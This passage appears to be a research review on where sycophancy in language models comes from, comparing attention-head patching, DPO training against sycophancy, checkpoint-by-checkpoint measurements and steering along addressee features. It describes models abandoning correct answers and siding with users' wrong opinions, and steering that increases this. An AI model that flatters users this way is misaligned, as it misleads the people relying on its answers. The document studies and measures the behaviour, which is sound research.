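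The head ranking measures only how heads respond to truth, and a model that learns to correct its users still needs that information. A second pair of models also suggests that the ranking has little to do with how often a model gives in. Zephyr-7B, which other developers made from Mistral-7B with preference training, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral. Pandey reports a correlation between head rankings of 0.846 before that training and 0.848 after it. Because the head rankings stay almost the same whether sycophancy falls tenfold or more than triples, they can't explain either change.

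Pandey also found signs of the shared heads before post-training. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, seven of the top 15 heads for one task were also in the top 15 for the other, about ten times the number expected by chance. This suggests that the base model already uses some of the same heads to distinguish true from false claims in both tasks.

### The lower starting rate

Pandey calls the circuit more accessible after training mainly because removing the sycophancy direction then has a larger effect. Part of the difference comes from Llama-3.3-70B's lower starting rate of agreement, which left more room for an increase. Llama-3.1-70B resisted 61% of wrong opinions, and its 10.5-point rise in agreement means that about 17% of those answers switched. If the same proportion had switched in Llama-3.3-70B, which resisted 96.5%, agreement would have risen by about 17 points. The extra room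 accounts for roughly 6 of the 16.5 additional points.

The remaining 10 points could arise without the direction becoming more influential. Llama-3.3-70B disagrees with many opinions that Llama-3.1-70B agreed with, and in some cases the margin may be narrow. Suppose the prompts where agreement stopped make up 35.5% of the total. If removing the direction switched 46% of them to agreement and still switched 17% of the rest, agreement would rise by 27 points. Pandey could test this by measuring the effect separately on prompts where Llama-3.1-70B agreed and prompts where it didn't.

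Another possibility is that the newer training reduced sycophancy by giving the falsehood signal more influence. Removing the signal would then undo more of the model's resistance. That would be a change in the mechanism, the opposite of masking. But the shared heads don't seem to have gained a larger role, since patching them restored about 13% of the gap in both models.

### Training against sycophancy

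Meta's two models may differ in many ways, so Pandey also trained two small models specifically to resist wrong opinions. Pandey used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. The 1,000 training pairs came from TriviaQA. The preferred replies corrected users who were wrong and agreed with users who were right, so a model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing.

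As a control, Pandey trained "sham" versions on the same prompts for the same amount of training, but swapped the preferred and rejected replies at random so that there was no consistent preference to learn. Pandey then repeated the test of whether a probe trained on users' opinions also detects false statements. The last three columns give the probe's AUROC.

| Model | Agreement before | Agreement after | Probe before | Probe after | Probe after sham training |
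|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

Both changes in the probe's score are within the margin of 0.05 that Pandey set in advance. The models became much less sycophantic while the information about the user's error stayed about as readable as before.

The sham control tests whether any kind of training would change the probe's score, but it adds little here because the score hardly changed under the real training either. It would be more useful for interpreting the fall in sycophancy, but Pandey doesn't report how often the sham-trained models agreed with wrong opinions. Training on random preferences is unlikely to reduce Mistral's sycophancy from 28% to 2%, but the smaller fall in Gemma is harder to judge without that figure. In Gemma, Pandey also measured the probe at layer 14, while the earlier transfer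 score of 0.83 came from layer 22, so any change in the later layers could have gone unnoticed.

Pandey reports one internal change after training, a closer link between the sycophancy and truth directions. Removing the truth direction reduced Mistral's sycophancy by 14% before training and by 22% after it. If these percentages refer to the rate of agreement, the reduction was about 4 points from a rate of 28% before training, but less than half a point from a rate of 2% after it. Removing the sycophancy direction gives better evidence of a closer link, since it widened Mistral's gap between true and false statements by 11% before training and narrowed it by 18% afterwards. Pandey gives no corresponding figures for Gemma before training.

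None of these measurements covers the opinion heads. Training could have weakened them, or left them alone and strengthened whatever opposes them, and the probe's score would be the same in either case. The pinpoint tuning experiments changed selected heads and measured the model's replies, but they also didn't measure what information those heads carried afterwards.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

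Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied when sycophancy appears by testing three model families whose developers had released a checkpoint after each main training stage. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine after the user proposes a wrong one. The opinion test measures how often it sides with a user's stated views, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating a user's feelings or accepting a questionable premise. The table gives scores in percent.

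| Test | Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
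| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Every model had at least 92% of its preference-trained score after supervised fine-tuning alone. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause.

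This is convincing for social sycophancy, where fine-tuning produced almost all of the increase. The 92% figure is less informative about opinions, because the base models already scored above 70%. Preference training added 7.2 of the 19.9 points that Tülu 3 gained over its base model. In OLMo 3, the largest rise (11.7 points) came in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, so human preferences probably don't explain it.

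Of the three tests, SycEval comes closest to measuring sycophantic agreement, and the base models score highest on it. This may be partly because the prompts differ. After the user's objection, the base models' prompt ends with "Revised Answer:", which cues a new answer, while the chat models receive the objection as another message. Without matched prompts, the drop in scores after fine-tuning is hard to interpret.

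### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for the data responsible. They extracted a sycophancy direction from the final checkpoint of each family, using 450 prompts in which a person states a view and then asks a question with two options. For each prompt $p_i$, they took the activation $a$ at the letter that agrees with the person, $c_i^+$, subtracted the activation at the other letter, $c_i^-$, and averaged the differences:

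$$v = \frac{1}{450}\sum_{i=1}^{450}\big[a(p_i,c_i^+) - a(p_i,c_i^-)\big]$$

Steering along $v$ shifted the model's choices most at layer 15 in SmolLM3, 13 in OLMo 3 and 12 in Tülu 3, so these layers were chosen. On 20 open-ended prompts, steering towards sycophancy raised a language model judge's score from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 in OLMo 3.

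Each training example $x$ then received a score for how far its average activation $\bar{a}(x)$ lies along this direction, compared with the average $\mu$ over the family's training data:

$$s(x) = \big(\bar{a}(x) - \mu\big)\cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Fine-tuning and preference data had the same average score in SmolLM3 (0.025). Preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052) and lower in Tülu 3 (0.001 against 0.014). But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were fine-tuning datasets. Directions from the base checkpoints led to the same conclusions.

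These averages are a poor measure of what a model learns from preference training, because DPO and similar methods train on the contrast between two replies. A dataset with an average score of zero can still make a model more sycophantic if the preferred replies score higher than the rejected ones. Yang and colleagues found this difference in all three families.

Some of the direction's score may reflect a warm tone or the word "Agree" rather than sycophancy. High-scoring examples tend to contain words such as "glad" and "pleased" and to describe named people, while low-scoring ones are drier. Strong steering also made the models answer "Agree" even when agreeing with the user required the answer "Disagree".

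The researchers acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data was written by larger models that had gone through preference training. Human preferences could therefore have influenced the smaller models before their own preference training began.

### Replying to someone

*No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that post-training links recognising an addressee to sycophancy inside the model. This is because post-training teaches the model to address someone, a quality the paper calls addressivity, and at the same time rewards it for satisfying that person. (This is a different team from Sun, Kong and colleagues, who studied persuasion.)

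Researchers looked for sparse autoencoder features that respond to signs of an addressee in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. One feature is more active after "Respond to what the user says" than after "Continue the following text". Others respond to the chat template or to first-person wording. Removing the directions for these features usually made both base and chat models worse at identifying whom a speaker was addressing in a group conversation, so base models already have some of this ability.

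Steering along the features significantly changed sycophancy in the intended direction in 112 of 120 comparisons in the chat models, but in only 4 of 64 in the base models. Weaker steering in the base models may explain part of this difference. In Gemma, the steering strength for the main feature was 70 in the chat version and 7 in the base version, though these are different features, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

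A second test steered the base and chat versions of each model with the same feature, taken from the base version, as they judged whether a user's wrong answer was right. Steering shifted the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits towards "yes" by 5.22 in chat Gemma and 1.80 in chat Llama, but barely changed it in the base models. This is better evidence that post-training strengthens the link. But "yes" was always the sycophantic answer, so the feature may just promote "yes", and in Llama the steering changed only 0.4% of the answers.

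The link is also weaker for facts than for social judgements. When users asked "Are you sure?", chat Gemma abandoned 75.5% of its correct answers. Steering along the main feature raised this to 85.1%, and steering along its opposite lowered it to 73.5%. The largest reduction on this test came from steering base Llama away from addressing someone, which cut its rate from 47.8% to 29.4%. This doesn't fit the claim that the effect is confined to post-trained models.

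The researchers then trained two base Gemma models themselves, labeling the other speaker "John" instead of "user". Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the rate of abandoned answers in the 2B model from 2% to 63%. In the 9B model, the rate only went from 58% to 59%, but social sycophancy rose sharply. Preference training then slightly lowered the rate of abandoned answers in both models.

Replacing "John" with five other names made little difference, and Sun, Jun and colleagues conclude that the presence of an addressee matters, whoever it is. The experiment supports the claim that it matters little who the addressee is, but it can't test whether having an addressee matters, because every version of the prompt had one.

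### Created, strengthened or exposed

All four studies find something relevant in base models: heads that carry a stated answer, heads that respond to falsehood, a high rate of abandoned answers, or features for recognising an addressee. None supports the idea that post-training builds the whole mechanism, but they disagree about what it adds. Chen and colleagues and Sun, Jun and colleagues report that it strengthens what is already there, Pandey describes a circuit that training can hide, and Yang and colleagues attribute most of the behaviour to pre-training and fine-tuning.

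Studies disagree on whether fine-tuning makes a model abandon more correct answers. Yang and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B abandoned more of them than Tülu 3, which is fine-tuned from it. Sun, Jun and colleagues found the reverse when they compared the same base model with Meta's chat version. The chat version abandoned 72% of its correct answers, and the base model 48%.

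The studies differ in their training recipes, prompts and the kind of pressure the user applies. In Yang and colleagues' prompts, the user proposes a wrong answer, which a base model can copy as it would copy any statement in a document. When the user only expresses doubt, there is no answer to copy, and the model has to treat the user's question as a reason to change its own answer. Post-training may therefore strengthen an existing tendency in the first case and teach a largely new response in the second. That would fit the finding that doubt and stated opinions engage different heads, though nobody has compared the doubt heads in a base and a chat model.

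Nobody has tracked the opinion heads across training stages either. The Tülu 3 checkpoints would suit this well because they were trained from the base model in which Chen and colleagues have already measured those heads. Repeating the patching experiment on the fine-tuned, preference-trained and final checkpoints would show at which stage, if any, the early heads' share of the effect doubles.
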